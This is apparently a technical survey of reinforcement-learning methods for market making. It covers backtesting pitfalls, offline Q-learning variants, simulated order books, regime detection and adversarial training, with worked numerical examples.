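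The firm ran the strategy in its own backtester. After setting the thresholds on one part of the data, the researchers tested the strategy once on a month of unseen data. It made more money than the firm's existing strategy, and more than two simple programs, one that always quoted at the best prices and one that quoted at random. Its Sharpe ratio (average profit divided by the standard deviation of profit) was above 3. This met the firm's standards, and the firm wanted to put the strategy into production. The paper contains no results from live trading.

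A month is a short test. Traders usually quote Sharpe ratios on a yearly scale, where 3 corresponds to an average daily profit of 0.19 standard deviations. Over 21 trading days, the uncertainty in that average (its standard error) is 0.22 standard deviations. If the paper's figure is on the yearly scale, the average daily profit is less than one standard error above zero. The uneven profits are another reason for caution. Zhong and colleagues report that the strategy sometimes lost money for several days in a row and then made a large amount in one day.

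### Quotes that arrive late

A backtest can also overstate an agent's performance by letting it act instantly. In reality, market data takes time to reach the agent and its orders take time to reach the exchange. Suppose the total delay is 80 milliseconds and the mid-price follows a random walk. If the price typically moves by 10 cents a minute, it moves by about 0.4 cents during the delay. If it typically moves by 50 cents a minute, it moves by about 1.8 cents. For a share with a spread of 1 cent, half the spread is 0.5 cents, so the first move is smaller than that and the second is more than three times as large. A delay that does little harm on a calm day can therefore leave quotes badly out of date on a volatile one.

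Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Latency and Inventory Risk in Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, added random delays to a replay of four Chinese stock-index contracts. The paper gives the range of these delays as 30–100 milliseconds in one place and 30–80 in another. The software collected orders and matched them every 500 milliseconds. Their agent, RELAVER, chose the price and size of each quote and how long to leave it in the book, so that the quote could keep its place in the queue instead of being constantly cancelled and resubmitted.

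During training, RELAVER also used a "teacher" program that had access to future prices. The teacher calculated good actions over ten steps, and the agent earned a better score for staying close to them. A separate model forecast the price over the next 15 seconds. If the agent's inventory conflicted with the forecast or exceeded a limit based on it, the system reduced the position with market orders.

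The main training data covered 138 days from January to July 2023, and the test covered the next 59 trading days. The table shows average profit per trading session, in thousands.

| Stock index | RELAVER | Best of five rivals | Avellaneda and Stoikov's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI 500 | 109.2 | 99.5 | 58.2 |
| SSE 50 | 89.2 | 15.3 | 2.0 |
| CSI 300 | 93.3 | 64.0 | 44.8 |
| CSI 1000 | 11.9 | 5.2 | −19.8 |

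RELAVER came first on all four, but its CSI 300 result varied so much (standard deviation 39.9) that its lead there is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues also removed RELAVER's parts one at a time on the CSI 500. Removing the forecasts hardly changed profit but tripled the average position from 81 to 244 units, while removing the teacher reduced profit from 109.2 to 68.2.

These results don't show how much the delays mattered, because every strategy faced them and none was tested without them. They may not have mattered much, because if an agent sends an order just after one round of matching, even a 100-millisecond delay leaves 400 milliseconds before the next. The order loses some priority but doesn't miss the round. The evidence on volatility is also limited. The paper describes two periods of "extreme volatility" in which RELAVER made money, but the index contract rose by only 1.4% in one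 and fell by 1.2% in the other.

### Learning from a trading desk's log

These methods all need a rule for deciding which quotes would have filled. Offline reinforcement learning in the strict sense doesn't need one, because it learns from a log of real trading, such as a firm's record of its own quotes. Both the fills in that log and the reactions of other traders actually happened.

Offline reinforcement learning seems to be rarely applied directly to market making. Bai and colleagues surveyed reinforcement learning in market making, portfolio management and the execution of large orders, and every study they covered used methods that generate new interactions during training. They recommend research on offline methods, partly because replaying recorded data can give wrong results when an agent's orders affect the market. Access to data is probably one obstacle. As Ragel and Challet point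 out, even the best public exchange data identifies orders but not their owners, so an outsider can't reconstruct what one market maker saw, did and earned.

The main technical difficulty comes from actions missing from the log. Suppose a desk quoted both tight and wide spreads in calm hours but only wide ones in turbulent hours, and its average results, counting later gains and losses, were as follows.

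| | Calm hours | Turbulent hours |
|---|---|---|
| Wide quotes | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Tight quotes | 1.00 | no data |

Q-learning, the temporal-difference method behind several of the agents above, estimates a value Q(s,a) for taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Its updates use this target:

target = r + γ·max Q(s′,a′)

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. The maximum is over all possible actions a′, including those the desk never tried in that state.

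The program therefore needs a value for the empty cell. In calm hours, tight quotes earned 0.50 more than wide ones. If the program extends this pattern to turbulent hours, it estimates 2.50. Suppose the true value is −3.00, because informed customers would take advantage of the tight quotes. The learned policy would then quote tightly in turbulent hours, which the desk had avoided. The error also spreads to calm hours, because when a calm hour leads to a turbulent one, the target for the calm hour includes the mistaken 2.50.

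This can happen even if the program's guesses are right on average. If it estimates the values of ten untried actions, some too high and others too low, and picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one whose value is too high. The error then persists because the program can't try the action and find out, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

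### Marking down untried quotes

Their solution, conservative Q-learning, lowers the values of actions that the log doesn't support. A common version chooses Q to minimise:

α · E[ log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) − Q̄(s) ] + ½ · E[ (Q(s,a) − target)² ]

E is an average over the recorded data. The first part is the new penalty, and the constant α sets its weight. The expression log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) is a smooth version of the maximum, so it is large when any action has a high value, whether or not the desk ever took it. Q̄(s) is the average value of the actions the desk took in that state. The penalty is therefore large when the program assigns a higher value to some other action than to the desk's usual ones. The second part is ordinary Q-learning, which penalises the squared difference between each estimate and its target.

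In the turbulent state, the values are 2.50 for tight quotes and 2.00 for wide ones. The smooth maximum is 2.97 and the desk's average is 2.00, so the penalty is 0.97 times α. Lowering the value of tight quotes to 0.50 reduces the penalty to 0.20 times α. The log contains no results for tight quotes in turbulent hours, so no recorded data counteracts this change. It does contain results for wide quotes, and the second part of the formula keeps their value close to 2.00. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the values of recorded actions as "anchored" in this way. The policy now quotes wide because wide quotes have the higher value.

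For closely related versions of the formula, Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value is very likely to be no higher than its true value in the states that the log covers. A firm would then be more likely to underestimate the policy than to overestimate it. However, the method also lowers the estimates for good actions that are rare in the log. If tight quotes were rare in turbulent hours but would sometimes have been profitable, an agent trained this way would probably never learn to offer them then.

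### Learning only from quotes the desk tried

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced implicit Q-learning, which never uses the empty cell. The method replaces the maximum in the target with a separate estimate, V(s′), calculated only from actions in the log. V(s′) is between the average value of those actions and the value of the best one.

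The method finds V by minimising a squared error, weighted by τ when an action's value is above V and by 1−τ when it is below. Suppose the desk used three different widths equally often in turbulent hours, with action values of 0, 1 and 2. If τ is 0.5, the weights are equal and V is the average, 1.00. If τ is 0.7, V is 1.31, and if τ is 0.9, it is 1.73. As τ approaches 1, V approaches 2 but never exceeds it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 0.7 as a compromise between using the best recorded actions and being misled by noise.

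The policy then imitates the desk's recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β·(Q−V)) so that actions whose Q is above V count for more. With β = 1, the agent would choose the best of the three widths 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the worst 9%. With β = 3, it would choose the best one 95% of the time.

Kostrikov and colleagues keep V separate from Q so that a lucky outcome doesn't make a bad action look good. A desk may quote badly and still profit because the price happens to rebound. Q averages over the different outcomes of the same action before V gives more weight to the better actions. This works if the log has enough similar cases to average over, which is least likely in turbulent markets.

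Conservative Q-learning assigns low values to untried quotes, whereas implicit Q-learning never evaluates them during training. Either method can outperform the desk by combining its best decisions from different occasions, but the data contain no evidence about quotes the desk never posted in comparable conditions. Both methods did well on standard tests, but most of those tests used simulated robots and games, where conditions don't change as they do in markets.

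### When most of the log is calm

If 5 of the 250 trading days in a log are turbulent, they make up 2% of the data. Training minimises the squared error averaged over all the data, so an error of 5.00 in every turbulent step adds about as much to that average as an error of 0.71 in every calm step. A program with limited capacity will therefore tend to fit the calm days well and the turbulent ones poorly.

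The level of caution in conservative Q-learning, set by α, is also hard to choose for both calm and turbulent days. The uncertainty in an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. With 49 times as many calm days as turbulent ones, estimates for turbulent conditions are about 7 times as uncertain, even before allowing for their more variable rewards. The proof by Kumar and colleagues uses a single α for the whole log, which has to be large enough for the least familiar state. An α that is safe for turbulent hours will therefore tend to make the agent copy the desk too closely in calm ones, while a smaller α gives it too little protection in turbulent ones.

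Even a large α gives no guarantee in a crash worse than any in the log, because the penalty applies only to states that the log contains. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may meet unfamiliar states once it is in use. Its quotes in those states depend on how the program happens to extrapolate.

No known study tests this problem directly in market making, but there is related evidence from robotics. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained simulated walking robots on a mixture of expert and random movements. Conservative Q-learning scored lower as the share of random movements grew. The two settings are only loosely comparable, since calm days are not bad data, but the result suggests that an algorithm can fail to learn from a small amount of valuable experience in a large log.

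A log may also include traders with different habits. During a sell-off, one trader holding 5 shares might lower both quotes to sell them, while another raises both quotes and waits for a rebound. A policy that stays close to both traders would set its quotes between theirs and carry out neither plan. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this general problem in *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL*. Their method gives more weight to recorded actions close to what the current policy would do, and it had the best score on five of nine simulated robot tasks.

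A designer can replay the 5 turbulent days more often during training. This stops the calm days from dominating the average, but it doesn't add any new crises, and the agent may memorise the ones it has. Collecting more years of data helps, although older records come from markets with different rules, participants and technology. Many firms also widen their quotes or withdraw in a crisis, so extra turbulent days may contain little evidence about how other ways of quoting would perform.

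### What a backtest cannot show

A policy learned from a log still needs to be tested before it trades. One option is to estimate its results from the same log, giving more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often. If the old desk quoted tightly in 1% of turbulent steps and the new policy would do so in 50%, each recorded case counts 50 times. The estimate then depends on a few events, and if the desk never quoted tightly in turbulent steps, the log has no cases to reweight. These methods also often require knowing how the old desk made its decisions. Zhong and colleagues did not have this information, even though they were working with the firm, so they relied on a backtest.

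A backtest can't show how competitors would respond. If the best recorded ask is 100.50 and the agent offers shares at 100.25, it has the best price in the replay until the recorded book moves. In a live market, a rival could match or beat that price within milliseconds. Leaving out this competition makes the backtest too optimistic, but Ragel and Challet's results suggest that ignoring reactions might make it too pessimistic. Firms can't apply a general correction because the direction of the error is unclear.

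A good result also doesn't show by itself that a strategy has a real advantage. If a firm tests 100 unrelated strategies that have none, the best will typically finish about 2.5 standard errors above zero by luck. That equals a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 in a one-year backtest, or 8.7 in a one-month backtest. Testing only once on unseen data, as Zhong and colleagues did, guards against this as long as nobody then adjusts the strategy and retests it on the same data.

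Finally, a backtest at one order size is weak evidence of how the agent would perform at a larger one, and a firm with a promising result will usually want to trade more. In the example at the start of this section, raising the agent's order from 4 shares to 40 would make it more than three quarters of the shares on offer at 100.50. The same customer would still arrive to buy 10 in the replay, which can't show how traders might react to the larger order.

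## Tests in simulated markets whose conditions change

Simulated traders can respond to an agent's orders, unlike the traders recorded in historical data. A researcher can also keep a simulated market turbulent for as long as an experiment needs. The drawback is that someone has to decide how the simulated traders behave.

### How a simulated order book works

A simulator has two parts. One keeps the list of waiting orders and applies the exchange's rules, so the agent's quotes join the same queues as everyone else's. The other generates the next order, and simulators differ most in how they do this. *Limit Order Book Dynamics and Order Size Modelling Using Compound Hawkes Process* (2023) sorts the methods into random arrival processes, artificial traders and neural networks trained on real data.

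In a "zero-intelligence" simulator, each kind of order arrives at random at a fixed average rate. *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (Moret and Lillo, 2026) uses a market that receives an average of 3.0 limit orders and 0.2 market orders per unit of simulated time. Each waiting order has about a 2% chance of being cancelled in that time. The order book settles at about 140 orders, because 2.8 cancellations and 0.2 trades then balance the 3.0 arrivals. The simulated traders have no reason to trade, but the price still moves whenever a market order takes the last unit at the best price. Such simple models can still be informative, since an exchange's rules can matter more than its traders' strategies. *Simulation and estimation of a point-process market-model with a matching engine* (2021) describes earlier work by Farmer and colleagues that showed this.

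Real orders arrive in bursts. A Hawkes process imitates this by letting every order temporarily raise the rate of further orders:

rate at time t = μ + Σ α·exp(−β·(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the basic rate, the sum runs over all past orders, and tᵢ is the time of each one. If μ is 1 per minute, α is 0.5 and β is 1, a single order raises the rate from 1.0 to 1.5, and a minute later it has fallen to 1.18. Each order triggers α/β = 0.5 further orders on average, so the long-run rate is 2 per minute instead of 1. With separate rates for purchases and sales, purchases can trigger more purchases, which produces runs of one-sided trading. According to *Simulation and estimation of a point-process market-model with a matching engine*, the main weakness is that the rates do not depend on the state of the book. If the spread becomes unusually wide, real traders hurry to post better prices, but a standard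 Hawkes process does not reproduce this.

Simulators with artificial traders replace these rates with rules of behaviour. In *Market Making with Learned Beta Policies* (Wang, Savani and colleagues, 2024), most traders have a noisy estimate of what the asset will be worth at the end of the session, and each demands a random profit margin. Informed traders know the final value exactly. Adverse selection then arises from the traders' decisions, but the designer must get many more rules right.

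### A learning agent against GLFT

Moret and Lillo first compared a learning agent with GLFT, the formula-based strategy, in steady conditions. To fit GLFT to their simulator, they placed many test orders at different distances from the mid-price and watched each for up to half a unit of time. They calculated the fill rate by dividing the number of fills by the total time watched. The rate fell by 89% for every extra tick of distance.

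The agent observes the market's spread, its own inventory and the volume at the two best prices on each side. It can quote at the best prices, move one quote but not both back by a tick, or improve one or both quotes by a tick if there is room. Its inventory can't exceed 8 units, long or short.

The agent is a distributional Q-network. For each action, it estimates the probability of 51 possible total rewards between −2 and 2, whereas an ordinary Q-network estimates only the average. This describes the possible outcomes more fully when fills are rare and results vary widely. The agent still chooses the action with the highest average. The reward is the gap between the price of each fill and the mid-price just afterwards, minus 0.001·q² at every market event and a further penalty when the inventory exceeds 4. Later changes in the value of the inventory don't count, so the agent gets no reward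 for betting on the direction of the price.

Moret and Lillo tested both strategies at several levels of caution, with 10,000 sessions for each. For a similar standard deviation, the agent earned more on average than GLFT.

### When most customers are on one side

The simulator then sent more buyers than sellers, or the reverse. GLFT lost money on average when the share of buyers was below about 42% or above about 58%, while the agent remained profitable between roughly 40% and 60%.

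Moret and Lillo's simplified model of GLFT shows where the losses come from. If 60% of market orders are purchases, the market maker sells more often than it buys, and in the long run it spends about a third of its time at the limit of owing 8 units. There it can only buy, which earns about 0.016 ticks per unit of time. Meanwhile, the excess of buyers pushes the price up by about 0.01 ticks per unit of time, so the market maker loses about 0.08 ticks per unit of time on the 8 units it owes.

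This calculation uses a very low risk aversion of one millionth. At that setting, an inventory of 8 moves GLFT's quotes by less than 0.006 ticks, and rounding to whole ticks removes that shift. If the simulated comparison used the same setting, GLFT had almost no inventory control apart from the limit. With a risk aversion of 0.1, the same inventory would move its quotes by 1.8 ticks.

In the main experiment, the share of buyers changed at random times. In each regime, the share was between 20% and 80%, and regimes lasted 60 market orders on average. GLFT roughly broke even when regimes were much shorter, averaging 15 orders, and lost more as they grew longer. The agent trained in steady conditions also failed. It kept reaching its inventory limit, which was when it had its worst losses. Multiplying its inventory penalty by five reduced the losses but did not prevent them.

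Moret and Lillo then trained a new agent in the changing market and gave it two extra inputs: an estimate of the current regime and a measure of which of its quotes was more likely to fill. The table compares the two agents over 100 long sessions, with the first agent's average profit in balanced conditions set to 100.

| | Average profit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, balanced customers | 100 | 10 |
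| First agent, changing regimes | −39 | 34 |
| New agent, changing regimes | 37 | 11 |

The new agent kept its inventory even closer to zero than the first agent did in balanced conditions.

These regimes differ in the direction of trading. The experiment doesn't test a market that becomes more volatile while buyers and sellers stay in balance.

### How the filter detects a new regime

The agent can't observe the true share of buyers, so a filter estimates it from the sequence of purchases and sales. The method is called Bayesian online change-point detection. It keeps a list of possible starting points for the current regime and a probability for each. If there have been B purchases and S sales since a given starting point, the chance that the next order is a purchase is:

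(B + 1) / (B + S + 2)

When an order arrives, the filter multiplies the probability of each starting point by the chance of that order given that starting point, and by 1 − h, where h is the chance that the regime has just changed. It then adds the newest order as a possible starting point, with a weight of h × ½, and rescales the list so the probabilities add up to 1. For regimes that last 60 orders on average, h is 1 − exp(−1/60), or 1.65%.

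For example, suppose the filter assigns a probability of 100% to the current regime having begun 18 orders ago, with 4 purchases and 14 sales since then. Its estimate of the buyers' share is 5/20, or 25%. Then five purchases arrive in a row. The probability that a new regime has begun is only 3% after the first purchase, 22% after the third and 59% after the fifth. The estimated buyers' share is then 66%. If the filter did not allow for a new regime, the same formula would give only 40%, because the old sales would still count in full.

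The filter gives the agent an estimate of the imbalance between buyers and sellers and the expected age of the regime. When the regime is young, the imbalance is still uncertain.

The measure of the agent's own quotes depends on their places in the queue. A quote with n orders ahead of it has an exposure of 1/(1 + n), and the measure is the bid's exposure minus the ask's, divided by one plus the sum of the two exposures. If the bid is first in its queue and the ask has three orders ahead of it, the measure is (1 − 0.25)/2.25 = 0.33. The agent is then more likely to buy next than one would predict from its two prices alone.

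### What produced the recovery

Moret and Lillo tested the new training conditions and the two signals only together, so their separate effects are unknown. The filter also used the simulator's true average regime length, which a real trader would not know.

The agents also differ in how much they discount later rewards, which may matter just as much. With every market event that passes before a reward arrives, it counts 3% less for the first agent but only 0.1% less for the new one. The inventory penalties for holding one unit indefinitely therefore add up to 0.03 ticks for the first agent and a full tick for the new one, while a sale at the best price typically earns about half a tick. The first agent had almost no reason to avoid a small position, and the new one had a strong reason, whether or not it could recognise a regime.

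No formula-based strategy received the filter's estimate. Testing a version of GLFT that raised its quotes when the filter detected more buyers would have shown how much of the recovery required learning. The profits also leave out trading fees and the cost of closing the final position.

The new agent coped fairly well with conditions outside its training. It stayed profitable when the average regime length was between 15 and 240 orders. Its profit fell by 6.1% when this average varied within a session, and by 15.8% when successive regimes also tended to favour the same side.

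Moret and Lillo then gave the agent more practice on the sequences of regimes where it did worst. They kept a pool of 256 sequences and a running score of the agent's losses on each. By the later stages of training, half the sessions used sequences picked at random. The other half favoured difficult ones, giving a sequence two standard deviations harder than average 2.7 times the weight of an average one. No sequence could take up more than 5% of the sessions, and new sequences regularly replaced the easiest ones. This is milder than training against an adversary that chooses market conditions, because every sequence still comes from the same random generator.

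The extra practice raised average profit by about 14% when regime lengths varied and by 17% when the direction also tended to persist. The standard deviation fell by about a quarter in both cases. Some of the gain came from more training. Compared with an equal amount of practice on randomly chosen sequences, the advantage was 9.4% and 7.0%, respectively, and that comparison is based on a single training run.

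### Bursts of orders and changing volatility

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, Gašperov and Kostanjčar trained an agent in a Hawkes simulator with eight kinds of order. They used soft actor-critic, a method that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. Across 1,000 simulated sessions, the agent made an average profit of 13.8, compared with 9.9 for a rule that always quoted at the best prices and 8.2 for the best rule that adjusted its quotes in proportion to inventory. The agent also held the smallest average position of the three, at 0.42 units.

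However, one of the agent's inputs was the difference between the current rates of buy and sell market orders, taken directly from the simulator. A real market maker would have to estimate this from past orders, and neither of the simple rules used it. The result therefore reflects the benefits of both learning and unusually good information.

Zimmer and Costa let several conditions change at once. Orders arrive in bursts, while the spread and the price trend drift around long-run averages. The variance of price changes follows a GARCH model:

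σ²ₜ = ω + a·ε²ₜ₋₁ + b·σ²ₜ₋₁

Here ω is a constant and ε is the last unexpected price change, so a large move raises the variance of the next one. The sum a + b determines how long turbulence lasts. Zimmer and Costa set a and b to 0.1 each, so only 20% of any excess variance is expected to remain after one step and 4% after two. With about one event per simulated minute, volatile spells fade within a few minutes, whereas turbulence in real markets can last for hours or weeks.

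Their agent learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can change the policy. They compared it with a benchmark formula they attribute to Avellaneda and Stoikov. The agent had a higher average daily return than the benchmark (0.0052% against 0.0030%) and a lower standard deviation (0.0118% against 0.0171%). Its Sortino ratio, which divides average return by the variation on the losing side, was also higher (0.75 against 0.43).

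The lower risk is more convincing than the higher return. Over 100 simulated sessions, the difference in average return is only about one standard error, assuming the standard deviations describe daily results. The benchmark is also weak, because its formula as printed has no inventory term and so never skews its quotes. The benchmark also always posted one share, while the agent could choose the size of its orders.

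The test used the same parameters as the training, so it doesn't show how the agent would handle unfamiliar conditions. The agent also didn't observe volatility directly, only price averages, an indicator of recent gains and losses, and the contents of the order book. The simulator's stated parameters for order arrivals give α/β = 1, at which each order triggers one more on average and trading should keep speeding up through the day. But the paper reports about one event a minute, so the simulator may differ from its description.

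### Traders who react to the order book

Cheridito and Weiss varied the mix of traders and trained a separate agent for each of their three markets: one with only random traders, one that adds imbalance traders, and one that also adds traders who follow the smoothed imbalance. They tested the two fixed rules that quote at the best prices, with and without skewed order sizes, and a third that quotes one tick further back. The table shows results for a capacity of 20 units.

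| | Random traders | With imbalance traders | With both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agent's average profit | 4.66 | 5.68 | 4.99 |
| Best fixed rule's average profit | 4.26 | 2.88 | 2.05 |
| Share of the agent's limit orders that filled | 60% | 53% | 44% |
| Share of filled volume placed at the best price | 75% | 65% | 62% |
| Share of filled volume placed at the third-best price | 0% | 2% | 8% |

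As adverse selection grew, the agents placed more of their orders away from the best prices, and fewer of those orders filled. Average profit was still higher in both mixed markets than among random traders alone, probably because an agent that can see the imbalance can predict the traders who follow it. Average profit fell from 5.68 to 4.99 when the second kind of trader joined.

Quoting further back doesn't require learning. In the hardest market, the rule that quoted at the best prices made 0.73 and the rule that quoted one tick further back made 2.05. That change closed about 30% of the gap between the best-price rule and the agent. A hand-written rule that also used the imbalance would have been a fairer benchmark. The experiment also doesn't show whether one agent could adapt as the mix of traders changed, because each agent was tested only in the market where it trained.

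Wang and colleagues compared markets with and without informed traders and found that no fixed strategy did well in both. Their learned policy widened its spread when the risk of trading with better-informed traders rose, and narrowed it when market uncertainty fell. They suggest that adjusting the spread this way may protect a market maker better than keeping its inventory as small as possible.

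### Bitcoin and Ether futures

In *Reinforcement Learning for Perpetual Futures Market Making*, Čekal (2026) trained one PPO agent for Bitcoin perpetual futures and another for Ether, each in a simulator with randomly changing volatility and spreads, and then tested them on recorded data. These contracts follow the price of an asset and never expire. Every second, the agent observed its exposure, the market's spread and a measure of recent volatility, and then set the centre and width of its quotes. The benchmark quoted a spread close to the market's and never skewed its quotes.

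Each test lasted 46 minutes. The simulated figures below are averages over six runs, and the historical ones come from a single period per contract in October 2021.

| | Quoted spread ($) | Fills | Average inventory (contracts) | Profit ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, simulated: agent | 12.19 | 851 | 0.038 | 4.3 |
| Bitcoin, simulated: benchmark | 5.77 | 1,961 | 0.200 | −19.9 |
| Bitcoin, historical: agent | 6.65 | 650 | 0.067 | −62.0 |
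| Bitcoin, historical: benchmark | 1.84 | 1,049 | 0.189 | −222.7 |
| Ether, simulated: agent | 1.34 | 248 | 0.330 | 4.2 |
| Ether, simulated: benchmark | 0.48 | 1,364 | 1.463 | −14.5 |
| Ether, historical: agent | 1.06 | 356 | 0.564 | −13.5 |
| Ether, historical: benchmark | 0.46 | 763 | 8.127 | −218.6 |

In all four tests, the agents quoted spreads at least twice as wide as the benchmark's, traded less and held much less inventory. They therefore behaved similarly in the simulator and on the recorded data, but they made money only in the simulator. On the recorded data, both the agents and the benchmark lost money.

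Nearly all the historical losses came from changes in the price of inventory. On Ether, the agent lost about 22 dollars to these changes per contract of average inventory, and the benchmark lost about 27. The agent lost less mainly because it held less inventory, and there is little sign that it timed its holdings better. Two 46-minute periods are far too short to show how the agents would perform at different levels of volatility.

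### Where the caution comes from

Smaller inventories, wider quotes and fewer fills recur across these experiments, but they don't always have the same cause. Čekal's reward directly penalised large positions and gave a bonus for reducing them, so the agent's smaller inventory is little evidence of what it discovered on its own.

Early training penalised quotes wider than the market's spread, so something else must explain the agent's wide quotes. In the simulator, the benchmark's narrower Bitcoin quotes lost 16.1 dollars, counting only the difference between each fill and the mid-price at that moment. By the same measure, narrow quotes gained 15.9 dollars in the historical test. The agent may have learned to quote wide partly because narrow quotes did worse in its simulator than in the real market, but one short historical period can't settle this.

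Cheridito and Weiss came closest to separating the causes. When they removed the inventory penalty in their hardest market, the agent's average profit rose slightly, from 4.99 to 5.16, and the standard deviation rose from 1.07 to 1.35. All the fixed rules earned far less. The agent's advantage in profit therefore did not depend on the penalty, and probably came from using order book information.

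The learning method also mattered. An agent has to try different actions during training, and Cheridito and Weiss compared two ways of randomising how it divides its orders between prices. With the same inputs and reward, the average result fell from a profit of 4.99 to a loss of 6.18 under the alternative method. An agent can therefore fail in a difficult market because of how it was trained, even when its inputs contain enough information to do well.

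### Profiting from a flaw in the simulator

Reinforcement learning reinforces any behaviour that earns a reward, including behaviour that exploits mistakes in the simulator. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) gives the example of an agent that trades at a price it could not have obtained in real time. Suppose a program shows the agent each minute's closing price and then lets it trade at the average price of the same minute. The agent will learn to buy whenever the close is above the average. It will appear to forecast prices very well, but only because it can buy at prices that are no longer available.

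Gašperov and Kostanjčar warn of a subtler flaw, "phantom gains" in simulators that draw prices and orders separately. An agent trained in such a simulator learns that it can safely sell to large buyers at a narrow spread.

A neural network trained on real orders can produce realistic data when it runs alone and still react unrealistically to a trader. In *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*, Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023) studied a network that generates the next order from a summary of the recent state of the market. An extremely simple market maker made large, consistent profits in it, and other strategies made unrealistic profits by placing orders that changed the network's inputs to their advantage. The network also moved the price more in response to limit orders than to market orders, which the researchers had not expected. They used these findings to build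 more realistic versions that were harder to exploit.

Hand-written traders are open to the same problem. In Cheridito and Weiss's simulator, the agent's own orders count towards the imbalance that other traders follow. Suppose the weighted volume is 100 on each side and the agent adds 20 units at the best bid. The imbalance becomes 20/220, or 0.09, and the imbalance traders start sending 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 buy orders per second, about five times the rate at which random traders buy in the hardest market. An agent could learn to attract buyers with a large bid and then sell to them at a higher price. Cheridito and Weiss's agent divided its orders almost equally between the two sides on average, but that doesn't show whether it behaved this way.

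The same feature may have hurt the fixed rule that skews its order sizes. When a program using this rule held too many units, it posted large sell orders, which would have prompted other traders to sell and pushed the price down before the program could reduce its position. This would help explain why skewing did more damage with 20 units than with 2.

*Agentic Trading* (2026) warns that policies which exploit a simulator can fail catastrophically elsewhere, especially when the market enters a new regime. An easy precaution is to run a crude strategy first, as Coletta and colleagues did, and to distrust any simulator in which it makes steady money. Researchers can also test a finished agent in a different type of simulator, which is unlikely to have the same flaw. For instance, an agent that has learned to profit from imbalance traders should lose that income in a zero-intelligence market,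 while one that controls its inventory well should keep most of its advantage.

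## Training against an adversary and the choice to stop quoting

A simulator that changes conditions at random will rarely turn the price against a market maker just when its inventory is largest. Adversarial training does this deliberately, by having a second learning program, the adversary, choose the market conditions. The adversary's reward is the market maker's reward with the sign reversed, so if the market maker loses 3 dollars, the adversary scores 3. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game.

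Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, were apparently the first to train a market maker this way. They split the trading day in Avellaneda and Stoikov's simulated market into 200 steps and let the adversary set three things at each step:

- the drift b, which is the average direction of the price, from −5 to +5 dollars a day
- the customer arrival rate A, from 105 to 175
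- k, which measures how quickly fills become rarer as a quote moves away from the mid-price, from 1.125 to 1.875

Volatility stayed at 2, so the adversary could not make the market more turbulent. Both programs saw only the time and the market maker's inventory. Real rivals know less than this adversary, since they can only guess the inventory from the quotes. The strongest drift moves the price by only 2.5 cents per step, while a typical random move is 14 cents, but it does damage because it always works against the market maker.

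### How an adversary creates caution

Suppose the game lasts a single short step, and b is the average price change in that step. The market maker's average gain is:

gain = λ₁·(δ₁ + b) + λ₂·(δ₂ − b) + b·q

δ₁ and δ₂ are the distances of the bid and the ask from the mid-price, λ₁ and λ₂ are the chances that these quotes fill, and q is the inventory. A purchase earns its distance from the mid-price plus any rise in the price, and a sale earns its distance minus that rise. The last term is the change in the value of the shares the market maker already holds.

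That last term matters most to the adversary. If the market maker holds 5 shares, the adversary picks the lowest b it can, and if the market maker owes 5, the adversary picks the highest. Either way, the market maker loses an amount proportional to the size of its inventory. The adversary therefore has the same effect as an inventory penalty, even though the reward doesn't include one.

The market maker's best reply is to bid 1/k − b below the mid-price and ask 1/k + b above it. With k = 1.5 and no drift, both distances are 0.67. If the market maker holds shares and the adversary sets b to −0.20, the bid moves to 0.87 below the mid-price and the ask to 0.47 above it. The spread is still 1.33, but both quotes are 0.20 lower. A risk-averse trader would skew its quotes in the same direction, yet this market maker cares only about its average gain. (The 2020 paper prints the two signs the wrong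 way round. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, give them correctly.)

An equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. Spooner and Savani proved that the one-step game has an equilibrium both when the adversary controls only the drift and when it controls all three settings. In the second case, the adversary also chooses the lowest A and the highest k, which leaves the market maker with as few fills as possible.

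In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees the market maker at least the average reward it gets against the adversary's own equilibrium policy, as long as conditions stay within the permitted ranges. The guarantee doesn't limit the loss on any single day.

Nobody has proved that training reaches an equilibrium in the 200-step game. Spooner and Savani trained both programs at the same time for a million sessions. They then froze each policy in turn and retrained the other against it. Neither policy changed, which suggests that the pair was close to an equilibrium.

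### Less risk without a penalty

They tested the finished agents in 100,000 sessions under standard conditions, with no drift and no adversary.

| Training conditions | Inventory penalty per step | Average profit | Standard deviation | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | none | 67.0 | 12.0 | 1.42 |
| Random | none | 66.7 | 11.8 | 1.36 |
| Adversary controls drift | none | 65.5 | 6.9 | 1.43 |
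| Adversary controls all three | none | 65.1 | 6.7 | 1.44 |
| Random | 0.001·q² | 65.9 | 7.2 | 1.44 |
| Random | 0.01·q² | 64.0 | 6.7 | 1.60 |

Training against the full adversary cut the standard deviation of profit by 44% and average profit by only 3%, compared with training in fixed conditions. The results were almost the same as those of Avellaneda and Stoikov's formula, which achieved an average profit of 65.0 with a standard deviation of 6.6 in the same market.

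However, a small inventory penalty achieves nearly as much. With an adversary, the designer has to choose the range of the drift instead of the size of the penalty, and this range has much the same effect. If the adversary can move the price by 5 dollars a day, holding one share all day can cost up to 5 dollars.

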